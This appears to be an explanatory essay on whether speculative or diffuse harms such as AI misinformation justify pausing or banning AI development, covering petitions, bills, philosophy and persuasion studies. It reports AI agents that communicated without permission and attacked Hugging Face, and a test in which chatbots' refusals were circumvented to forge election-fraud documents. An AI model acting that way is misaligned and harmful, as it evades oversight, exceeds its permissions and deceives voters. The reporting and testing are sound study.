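# Whether speculative harms such as misinformation justify banning or pausing AI development

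## Calls to pause or ban AI, and the harms they cite

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and even some heads of AI companies have proposed pausing, slowing or banning AI development. Many expect people to lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Some worry about jobs, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some worry that AI will fill news, search results and conversation with false material until people can no longer tell what to believe. This last harm is an awkward reason to stop a technology, because nobody is sure how large it is or will be, and it is spread so thinly across so many people that no single victim can show its size. Whether harms like this could justify a pause or a ban is a narrower question than whether AI is dangerous, and it helps to know first who has asked for what, and why.

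Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. For example, someone who forges a photograph of a flooded hospital to embarrass a mayor spreads disinformation, while a neighbour who believes the picture and shares it spreads misinformation. A chatbot that invents a court ruling without anyone intending to deceive also produces misinformation.

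### Development, release and use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Making one begins with a training run, in which a company runs many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while the model learns to predict text, and often images and sound, from an enormous collection of examples. The total computation used, or "compute", is the usual rough measure of how powerful the model will be. The company then trains the model further, on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test it for dangerous abilities before release. The company may give customers access through an app or a programming interface, or it may publish the model's weights (the numbers set by training) for anyone to download, after which nobody can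 recall them.

A government could step in at any of these points. Halting development stops the training run, so the more capable model never exists. Halting release still lets the company train the model and use it internally. Forbidding a use restricts neither development nor release. For example, a law against publishing faked recordings of election candidates would apply to campaigns but not to laboratories.

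A pause halts the training of more capable models until a set date or until some condition is met. A ban has no built-in end, and it may cover development, release or particular uses. People use the two words loosely. Fortune (2023), for example, reported the first famous call for a pause under a headline about a six-month ban.

### The open letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted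 governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general.

The best-known call for a pause presents its reasons as a series of questions, beginning with "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" The others concern automating away all the jobs, building minds that might outnumber and replace humans, and losing control of civilization. Misinformation gets only that one sentence, and the signatories did not explain how halting work on models above GPT-4 would keep untruth out of those channels. The most directly relevant remedy is watermarks and records of origin that help tell real material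 from synthetic, but the signatories listed these separately, as work for developers and policymakers to do in parallel.

Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute explained the letter in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said the pause would bind only the handful of companies able to train models "more powerful than GPT-4", and would not affect other research or products already on the market. Because nobody could say exactly what that phrase meant, the institute suggested a threshold of training compute. It also responded to critics who thought the letter neglected harms that AI was already causing. It listed misinformation among those harms, along with discrimination and the concentration of economic power, and attributed them to AI systems "of any capacity", and so not especially to the large future models that the pause concerned.

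Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so people to sign the letter. Institute staff had written it in consultation with the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Everyone else saw the text only when asked to sign. By the end of March, the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. It also admitted that pranksters had added false names after the letter leaked early. The total eventually reached 31,810 signatures.

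No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July. The same week as the letter, a separate group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models. This would have allowed training to continue. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked on his blog for a coherent reason to stop. Later that year the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published an open letter about only one harm, human extinction.

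By September 2023, when the six months would have run out, the idea had few defenders even among people who thought AI might destroy the world. Some of them held a written debate that month, and the organisers could not find one person to argue for the pause as the letter framed it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of the debate, describes the letter as a compromise that people had signed to show support for one or another of the positions it lay between. Several of those positions had sharper outlines:

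- A "surgical" pause would come just before dangerous systems arrived and last no longer than the leading laboratories' head start over their rivals.
- A "regulatory" pause would last until an agency, on the model of the one that approves medicines in the United States, could vet frontier models.
- A total stop would go on for as long as anyone could sustain it.

Others in the debate wanted no pause at all. Misinformation came up only briefly, as one of the things a regulator might check a model for. The blogger granted that regulation heavy enough to stall progress would depress anyone who expected AI's problems to amount to "more spam or something".

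### From GPT-4 to superintelligence

The next big petition, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, concerns AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of such systems until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Because the prohibition could be lifted under these conditions, it is closer to a pause of unknown length than to a ban. Russell, who signed, seems to have seen it that way, describing it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

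The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, and by August 2026 the institute had 134,015 signatures. The harms it listed were economic obsolescence and disempowerment; losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; risks to national security; and extinction. Propaganda and untruth were no longer on the list. Among the signatories Hardin quotes, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt came closest to that earlier concern, with a remark about AI turning people into "slop junkies".

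An incident in July 2026 brought the subject into legislatures. Roughly 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks on their own) used a message board without permission and exchanged some 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted some of the messages in a post demanding an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence (Tech Times UK, *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'*, 2026). OpenAI released its new model Astra the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose account of the agents Sanders had cited, objected that pausing right then would raise the risk of an AI takeover,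 and asked what the pause would be used to do.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas also announced a bill that day, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Its broad definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By late 2026, a regulator could plausibly argue that some existing models qualify. The harms covered in the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, are AI escaping human control, agents hacking other companies, viruses designed with AI as a step towards bioweapons, and the power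 of a few "oligarchs". The announcement doesn't mention false content or jobs. The bill was before Congress by 23 September, according to The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026).

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel brought to Parliament in September. The bill is a ban in the strict sense. It would create one offence of developing superintelligence, whether on purpose or recklessly, and another of deploying or operating it, with sentences of up to life. It defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. In PoliticsHome, Sobel cited the risk of extinction and the danger that nobody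 would be able to control such a system once it existed.

One clause of the British draft comes close to covering misinformation. Ministers would have to treat "human manipulation capability" as a warning sign that a system is nearing superintelligence, and developers would have to take precautions against improving that capability. But the clause applies only if an AI could persuade or deceive people into actions that foreseeably cause serious harm or endanger the public, and the draft excludes any opinion or expression that human rights law protects. It would probably not cover an AI that persuaded a million people to believe and repeat something false.

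The bill is unlikely to pass. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, bills from individual members very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support this one, though they were exploring narrower national security measures. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to reconsider (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

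### The companies

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, called for slowing AI development in mid-September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a misaligned swarm (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend) might do with greater abilities. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the risks.

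In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. Under Amodei's plan, training would continue, but outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress, and governments would try to bring in China and other authoritarian states. Amodei thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

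Sam Altman of OpenAI broadly agreed, saying that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote about preserving human control and deciding when development should "slow or stop". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards because "people won’t want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Kitson, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, 2026). He accepted that a single firm might pause over a safety concern and objected only to an industry-wide slowdown (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asked why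 the company then winning the race, with an upcoming stock market listing, should help decide its speed.

The table lists the harms each of these people or groups named. For Altman, Lehane and Zuckerberg, it covers the remarks reporters quoted.

| Who, and when | Loss of control | Misinformation | Jobs | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, open letter, March 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Humans becoming obsolete; disruption of democracy |
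| Future of Life Institute, statement, October 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Extinction, civil liberties, national security |
| Sanders and Casar, post and bill, September 2026 | Yes | No | No | Hacking, bioweapons, power of a few companies |
| ControlAI and Sobel, UK bill, September 2026 | Yes | No | No | Extinction, national security, manipulation into harmful acts |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Cyberattacks, bioterrorism |
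| Altman and Lehane, September 2026 | Yes | No | No | Cybersecurity |
| Zuckerberg, September 2026 | Misaligned agents | No | No | None |

A "no" in the misinformation column is weak evidence about what a call's supporters fear. People who want to ban superintelligence naturally write about harms that only superintelligence could cause, and the Future of Life Institute called misinformation a serious present harm in the same month that it asked for the pause.

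The 2023 passage about propaganda and untruth reappeared once in 2026, quoted word for word in the findings of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a March draft from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions. These include federal approval of AI products before release, protection against job losses, no increase in household electricity bills and a local right to refuse a site. None of the conditions mentions false or misleading content.

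## What makes a harm speculative or diffuse

One objection to stopping AI because of misinformation is that the harm is speculative, meaning nobody has proved it. Another is that the harm is diffuse, meaning nobody in particular seems to suffer it. These objections are easy to confuse, but a harm can be thoroughly proved and still have no obvious victim. The first objection is about evidence, while the second is about how many people suffer and how much each of them loses.

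### Whether it happens, how large it is and what causes it

A harm is speculative as long as evidence has not established that it occurs, how large it is, or what causes it. People doubted the harm from leaded petrol on each of these grounds in turn.

General Motors began promoting tetraethyl lead, a fuel additive that stops engines knocking, in the early 1920s. In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public realized the danger. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) recounts that Henderson told a government hearing the next month that 999 doctors in 1,000 would probably miss a mild case of poisoning from inhaled lead. Laboratories could not measure small enough amounts of lead until the 1940s. Henderson therefore had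 good grounds for suspicion but no way to show that exhaust fumes were harming the general public.

Doctors knew that high doses of lead were dangerous. In the 1970s the US Centers for Disease Control set its threshold for concern at 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of a child's blood, about the level at which symptoms become visible, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*. There was no convincing evidence that low doses reduced IQ until 1979, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*. That year Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on IQ tests and behaved worse at school, even without clinical signs of poisoning.

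The cause of lead exposure was still in dispute, since many experts blamed old paint. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, recall that the lead industry insisted airborne lead contributed almost nothing to people's exposure. Soil surveys in Baltimore and Minnesota later pointed to traffic as a major source. The share of young American children with elevated blood lead fell by 98% between the late 1970s and about 2000, as leaded petrol disappeared.

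Bridbord and Hanson drafted the first health-based federal limit on lead in petrol, and the Environmental Protection Agency issued it in December 1973, more than five years before Needleman's study. The agency held that the law did not require "irrefutable evidence of harm". So calling a harm speculative does not settle whether to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. The airline should worry more about missing a real defect than about a false alarm, and so delay the flight, whereas scientists guard mainly against false positives and keep a claim out of the textbooks until the proof is strong.

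A harm is not speculative just because it lies in the future. Nobody knows whether a given house will burn down next year, but insurers know roughly how often houses do. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Decision theorists still speak of decisions under risk when the probabilities are available, and of decisions under uncertainty when they are missing or known only roughly (for example, a chance of rain between 0.1 and 0.4). Some add "ignorance" for cases with no information about probabilities at all.

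Only idealised dice and coins have perfectly known probabilities, so almost every real decision involves some uncertainty. *Risk and uncertainty*, an online essay, criticises people who treat the distinction between risk and uncertainty as all or nothing, and a scale does seem better. A bank with ten years of fraud records can estimate next year's losses fairly well, though less well if criminals have just acquired new tools. Nobody has a record of advanced AI systems wiping out their makers, so any probability of extinction has to rest on argument and judgement.

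### Small losses and large totals

A diffuse harm is spread so thinly across so many people that no single victim or event shows its size. It may still be certain and enormous. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that lead had lowered Americans' IQ by a total of about 824 million points by 2015. That is only about 2.6 points per person, according to HealthDay's *Many U.S. Adults Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (2022), and no parent could have noticed it in one child. Researchers often call the effects of environmental chemicals on children "clinically insignificant", but Holtcamp (2012) points out in *Brain Tax* that this describes the effect on one child and can mislead about the effect on a population.

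In *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argues that effects too small to notice can still matter morally. In one of his cases, a thousand wounded men are intensely thirsty, and a thousand other people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart. The men will share the water equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he cannot notice, but all the pints together give him a whole one. If imperceptible effects never mattered, nobody would have a reason to pour.

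Parfit showed that this view leads to an absurdity. Suppose that 100 people have already poured, so that each man will get a tenth of a pint. Now make two assumptions:

- (A) Pain cannot get better or worse unless the sufferer could notice the difference.
- (B) If one pain is at least as bad as another, and that one is at least as bad as a third, the first is at least as bad as the third.

When the 101st pint is added, no man notices a difference, so by (A) his thirst is at least as bad as before. The same is true of each later pint, up to the thousandth. By (B), a man who drinks a whole pint is then at least as thirsty as he would have been after a tenth of a pint, which is plainly false. Parfit rejected (A) because he thought people can mind a pain slightly less without being able to tell. Anyone who rejects (B) instead must still accept that acts with imperceptible effects can be wrong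 because of their combined effect.

The same reasoning applies to harms. In Parfit's best-known case, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. Every victim ends up in agony, though no torturer has made anyone noticeably worse off. Parfit at first thought it might be safest to say that each torturer acts wrongly by belonging to a group that causes agony. But this would excuse a lone torturer who adds one imperceptible shock to pain from natural causes, and Parfit thought that torturer was acting wrongly too. Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to groups altogether in the draft *What We Together Do*. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, also finds group membership insufficient by itself, since a person who poured water only to show solidarity could hold up a banner instead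 and keep the water.

In all of these cases the contributions are tiny, but each victim suffers a great deal. A harm that is spread thinly across its victims is different. In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan (2021) imagines another thousand button-pressers, each of whom gives a barely perceptible shock to a thousand people. No two of them shock the same person, so a million people each feel one slight pain. McMahan assumes that the torturers' shocks are also just perceptible, so the total pain is the same in both cases. He still judges the torturers' acts much worse, because they add to their victims' agony.

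Parfit therefore gives good reason to count small effects, but adding them up may not be the right way to weigh them. The small effects of false content could build up in the same people or be spread across many. If the same people see thousands of false stories about a vaccine and end up refusing it, each story contributes a little to a serious harm. If a million people each become slightly less sure of one fact, the harm to each is slight, although together these changes could still decide a close election.

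Nefsky also discusses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's distinction between what accumulates and the outcome people care about. In Parfit's example, water accumulates in the cart, but what matters is the men's thirst. A count of fake articles, like a measurement of the water, doesn't measure how many people believed the articles or what those people did next.

### Six cases

The table sorts six cases by evidence and distribution. Leaded petrol appears twice, before and after the studies that established its harm.

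| | Concentrated | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Established** | A fake robocall to voters; AI-assisted fraud; a flawed hiring system | Leaded petrol after the epidemiology |
| **Speculative** | Human extinction through AI | A gradual fall in trust in news; leaded petrol before the epidemiology |

Suppose someone clones a candidate's voice and phones 20,000 people the night before an election to say that voting has moved to Thursday. Investigators can establish the deception and its victims by finding the recording, the phone records and some of the people who stayed at home. But the claim that the calls changed the election result may always remain speculative.

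Fraud can reach many thousands of people without being diffuse, because each victim loses a sum that matters. A pensioner who sends her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice knows what she has lost, and her bank has a record of it. Fraud would be diffuse if a thief took one penny from each of ten million accounts. The losses from fraud are easier to establish than how much AI has added to them.

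The hiring system is a less obvious case. Suppose an audit finds that the software lowers older applicants' chance of a job from 10% to 9%. Out of every 1,000 older applicants, about ten lose a job they would otherwise have got. That is a serious loss for each of them, so the harm is concentrated, even though nobody can identify them. Before the audit, the harm would have been speculative. Even afterwards, the employer might dispute that the system is unfair. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible with one another.

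Leaded petrol shows that being speculative and being diffuse are independent properties of a harm. Its harm was spread as thinly in 1985 as in 1965, but the evidence for it was far better by 1985.

Surveys can record a fall in trust in news, but they cannot easily show that AI caused it. Partisan politics, bad reporting or alarm about misinformation might also explain it. Curl and Rozenshtein note that when the public believes fakery is widespread, that belief itself erodes trust and makes authentic material easier to dismiss. The fall is not always a harm, since a reader who stops trusting an unreliable newspaper is better off. Any harm is diffuse because each reader becomes only a little more suspicious.

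Extinction would not be a diffuse harm, even though it would affect everyone, because each person would lose their life. It belongs in the speculative row because nobody has established that AI would cause it. The Center for AI Safety said in a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, among them Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. So many informed signatories are a reason to take the possibility seriously, but the statement contains no argument to check.

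American states have so far legislated mostly against concentrated harms from AI fakes. By Curl and Rozenshtein's count, over half have laws on deceptive AI material in election campaigns, and nearly all prohibit fake intimate images made without consent.

### The dispute over the word

People on opposite sides of AI policy call each other's worries "speculative". National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) is a commentary supporting a moratorium on state AI rules, not on AI development. It attributes much of the fear of AI, including fear of AI-generated falsehoods, to "speculative anxieties". It accepts that AI lets bad actors spread false content quickly and cheaply, but says the evidence suggests that this has not poisoned the information ecosystem. It argues that regulators should deal with demonstrable harms.

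To make this case, the writers would need studies that could detect a small effect on each of a very large number of people and found none. Failing to find harm means little if the instruments are too coarse, as they were for lead before the 1940s. The writers' own worry is also partly speculative. They cite a study that found a surge in liability risk for polymer suppliers held back innovation in medical implants, but they can only guess whether AI rules would have a similar effect.

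*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) treats synthetic media as a present harm rather than a speculative one. It responded to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of large language models. The statement objected that the letter dwelt on "hypothetical risks" from powerful digital minds while people were suffering harms that were "real and present". It listed the exploitation of workers, the concentration of power and an explosion of synthetic media that "endangers our information ecosystem". Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, told reporters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

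Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch, calls discrimination, information pollution and deepfakes "current, documented problems" in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Tobacco companies used to fend off regulation by demanding more research, and Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do so by talking about the end of civilisation, which makes present harms look small.

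Even if these critics are right about the executives' motives, that has no bearing on whether the danger exists. They are also only partly right to describe information pollution as documented. Plenty of synthetic media exists, but to show that it is damaging public knowledge, they would need evidence that it changes what people believe or do, and that the change would not have happened without AI. The evidence that some automated systems discriminate is more direct, because an auditor can compare how a system treats different groups.

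Dario Amodei and others argue that loss of control has become less speculative since the attack on Hugging Face. They are right to the extent that nobody can now dismiss unauthorised attacks by AI agents as imaginary. But the incident doesn't establish that future systems could take over much of the internet, let alone kill everyone. To establish that, they would need to show that the behaviour persists or worsens as models become more capable, that safeguards will not keep up, and that people could not recover from a larger failure.

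### Severity, reversibility and compensation

Severity, meaning how badly a harm affects the people it reaches, matters for policy along with evidence and distribution. If McMahan is right, a million slight pains may be less bad than a thousand cases of agony with the same total pain, and a policy based only on total losses would not reflect the difference.

Some harms continue after their cause ends. Children's blood lead fell quickly once petrol no longer contained lead, but adults who lost IQ points in childhood will not get them back. The lead also stayed in city soil. Mielke found that soil lead in New Orleans fell after Hurricane Katrina, whose storm surge had covered the city in cleaner sediment. When a harm is hard to undo, there is a stronger case for waiting for better evidence before risking it.

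Compensation is easiest when the victim and the loss are both known. A bank can refund a customer after a fraud. The ten people who lost jobs to the hiring software have a claim in principle, but none of them can prove it individually. Someone who has lost 2.6 IQ points has an even weaker claim, because no test can show what their score would have been. Lawsuits therefore do little to deter diffuse harms, and governments have to rely more on prevention or on taxing the source. Compensation would be impossible after an extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

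## What AI-generated misinformation has been measured to do

False content does harm only if someone sees it, believes it or at least becomes less sure of the truth, and then changes what they do, such as how they vote or whether they vaccinate a child. Researchers can count synthetic adverts and test persuasion on tens of thousands of people, but they know much less about how often people see such material in ordinary life or what they do afterwards.

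### Production

American campaigns spent almost nothing on AI adverts in 2024 but spent heavily on them in the 2026 midterm elections. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 political adverts "generated or enhanced" with AI by early September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) counted 220 by mid-October, and Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) gives the same $137 million spending figure. Final spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Groups affiliated with the Republicans ran 90% of the adverts.

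These figures count adverts that use AI, whether or not they are false. They would include both an advert with an AI-generated stormy sky behind an accurate claim about taxes and one that makes a rival appear to say something he never said. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that over 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, so voters often had no way of knowing that AI was involved. The growth rate is huge in large part because spending started so low. If $187 million is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, campaigns spent less than about $62,000 nationwide that year.

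The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested whether ordinary chatbots would help someone fabricate evidence of election fraud. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the resulting brief, described the tests in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). All the major chatbots gave advice on making convincing content. When the testers asked for a hundred prompts to paste into image generators, most of the chatbots refused on the grounds that this was disinformation, but xAI's Grok wrote them. Every image tool the testers tried then produced at least a fair number of deceptive pictures, some with government seals and real officials that nobody had requested.

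The refusals were also easy to get around. One version of ChatGPT refused to forge a federal document about a cover-up of election fraud, but offered to make a joke version from the "Department of Hypothetical Security". The testers accepted, then gave the result to a faster version of ChatGPT and asked it to remove the label and restore the real department's name, which it did in a second. Chatbots were also bad at recognising AI-generated images, and sometimes credited them to real photographers.

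Misinformation is easy to produce with AI, and the safeguards against it are weak, but it was already easy to produce without AI. Anyone can lie, put a false caption on an old photograph, or slow down a video until a politician seems drunk.

### Exposure

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a review of cases from the 2024 elections, argues that distribution is the main bottleneck for influence operations (organised and often covert attempts to sway the public). Generative AI makes false content easier to produce, but it doesn't make it easier to get people to look at it. The midterm spending fits this argument, since by mid-October advertisers had spent an average of more than $600,000 promoting each AI advert.

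*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a long review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, makes the most detailed case for scepticism. It argues that more false content leads to more belief in it only if people were short of false content before, and the internet already holds plenty that nobody reads. Most people get their news from a few sources they know, and the research cited in the review finds that exposure to false and inflammatory material is low and concentrated among a small fringe who look for it. Making a fake more realistic doesn't add much to its influence either, because people judge a video largely by who posted it, so a shaky phone clip shared by the BBC will have more influence than a flawless one from a stranger.

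Chatbots may be an exception, because people go to them with questions. Simon and Altay cite a 2025 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI to get the latest news. That figure understates exposure, since people can encounter political claims while asking about something else, and overall use has grown quickly. Norden told Hendrix that about half of Americans now use chatbots and a quarter use one every day.

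The Brennan Center's testers posed as believers in election conspiracy theories and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed. Every chatbot disputed every theory, but half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three contained a factual error. Some citations were broken links, many of them to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. A wrong detail in a rebuttal of a false theory probably does little harm, though a wrong polling date could keep someone from voting. The theories were also old, and chatbots could draw on years of published rebuttals, so the results are weaker evidence of how they would handle a rumour that starts on election night.

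### Belief

Two studies published together in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, measured how far a chatbot can change someone's political views. In the *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, about two months before the 2024 election. Participants rated the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after the chat. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The larger shift was about four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in 2016 and 2020.

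The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants). The chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points, which David Rand, one of the senior authors, called "shockingly large". In Canada, the effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the model from using facts and data, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters*. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies by Vargiu and Nai (2025).

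A shift of 10 points means that the average rating rose by a tenth of the scale, not that one voter in ten changed sides. A voter whose rating rises from 10 to 20 still dislikes the candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that the chatbots rarely changed how people planned to vote.

How chatbots compare with adverts also depends on the adverts. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment in which 5,267 participants either talked to a chatbot or watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, on immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage. The chatbot and the videos were almost equally persuasive. A chatbot may therefore be far more persuasive than an average advert but no more persuasive than a well-chosen one, which takes a fraction of the time.

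The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was much larger. It recruited 76,977 British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. The researchers measured how much more participants agreed with the model's assigned position afterwards than a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

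This study is especially useful for judging a pause, because it separates what comes from a model's size from what comes from later choices:

- **Size.** Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points of persuasion. On that trend, a model with a hundred times the compute of the largest in the study would gain about 3.2 points.
- **Post-training.** Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after the initial run, differed by 3.5 points.
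- **Prompting.** Simply telling a model to use lots of facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.
- **Personalisation.** Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

In one inexpensive kind of post-training, the researchers trained a separate model to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the predictor chose one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A limit on the size of new training runs would not stop anyone from doing this with a model they had already downloaded.

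*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders, including top performers from a persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters lost to the AI even though they chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then let them practise against the AI, review their earlier conversations and see what it would have said in their place.

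| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

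### Persuasion and accuracy

These experiments are evidence about misinformation only to the extent that the chatbots said false things. Changing someone's mind is not in itself a harm, and a chatbot that changes a voter's view by giving her true and relevant facts about a tax plan has not misinformed her.

In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims made by chatbots trying to persuade people and rated 81% of them as accurate. Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o, from March 2025, was accurate 62% of the time when told to pack in information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate. The average was fewer than six claims, of which about one (16%)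 was inaccurate.

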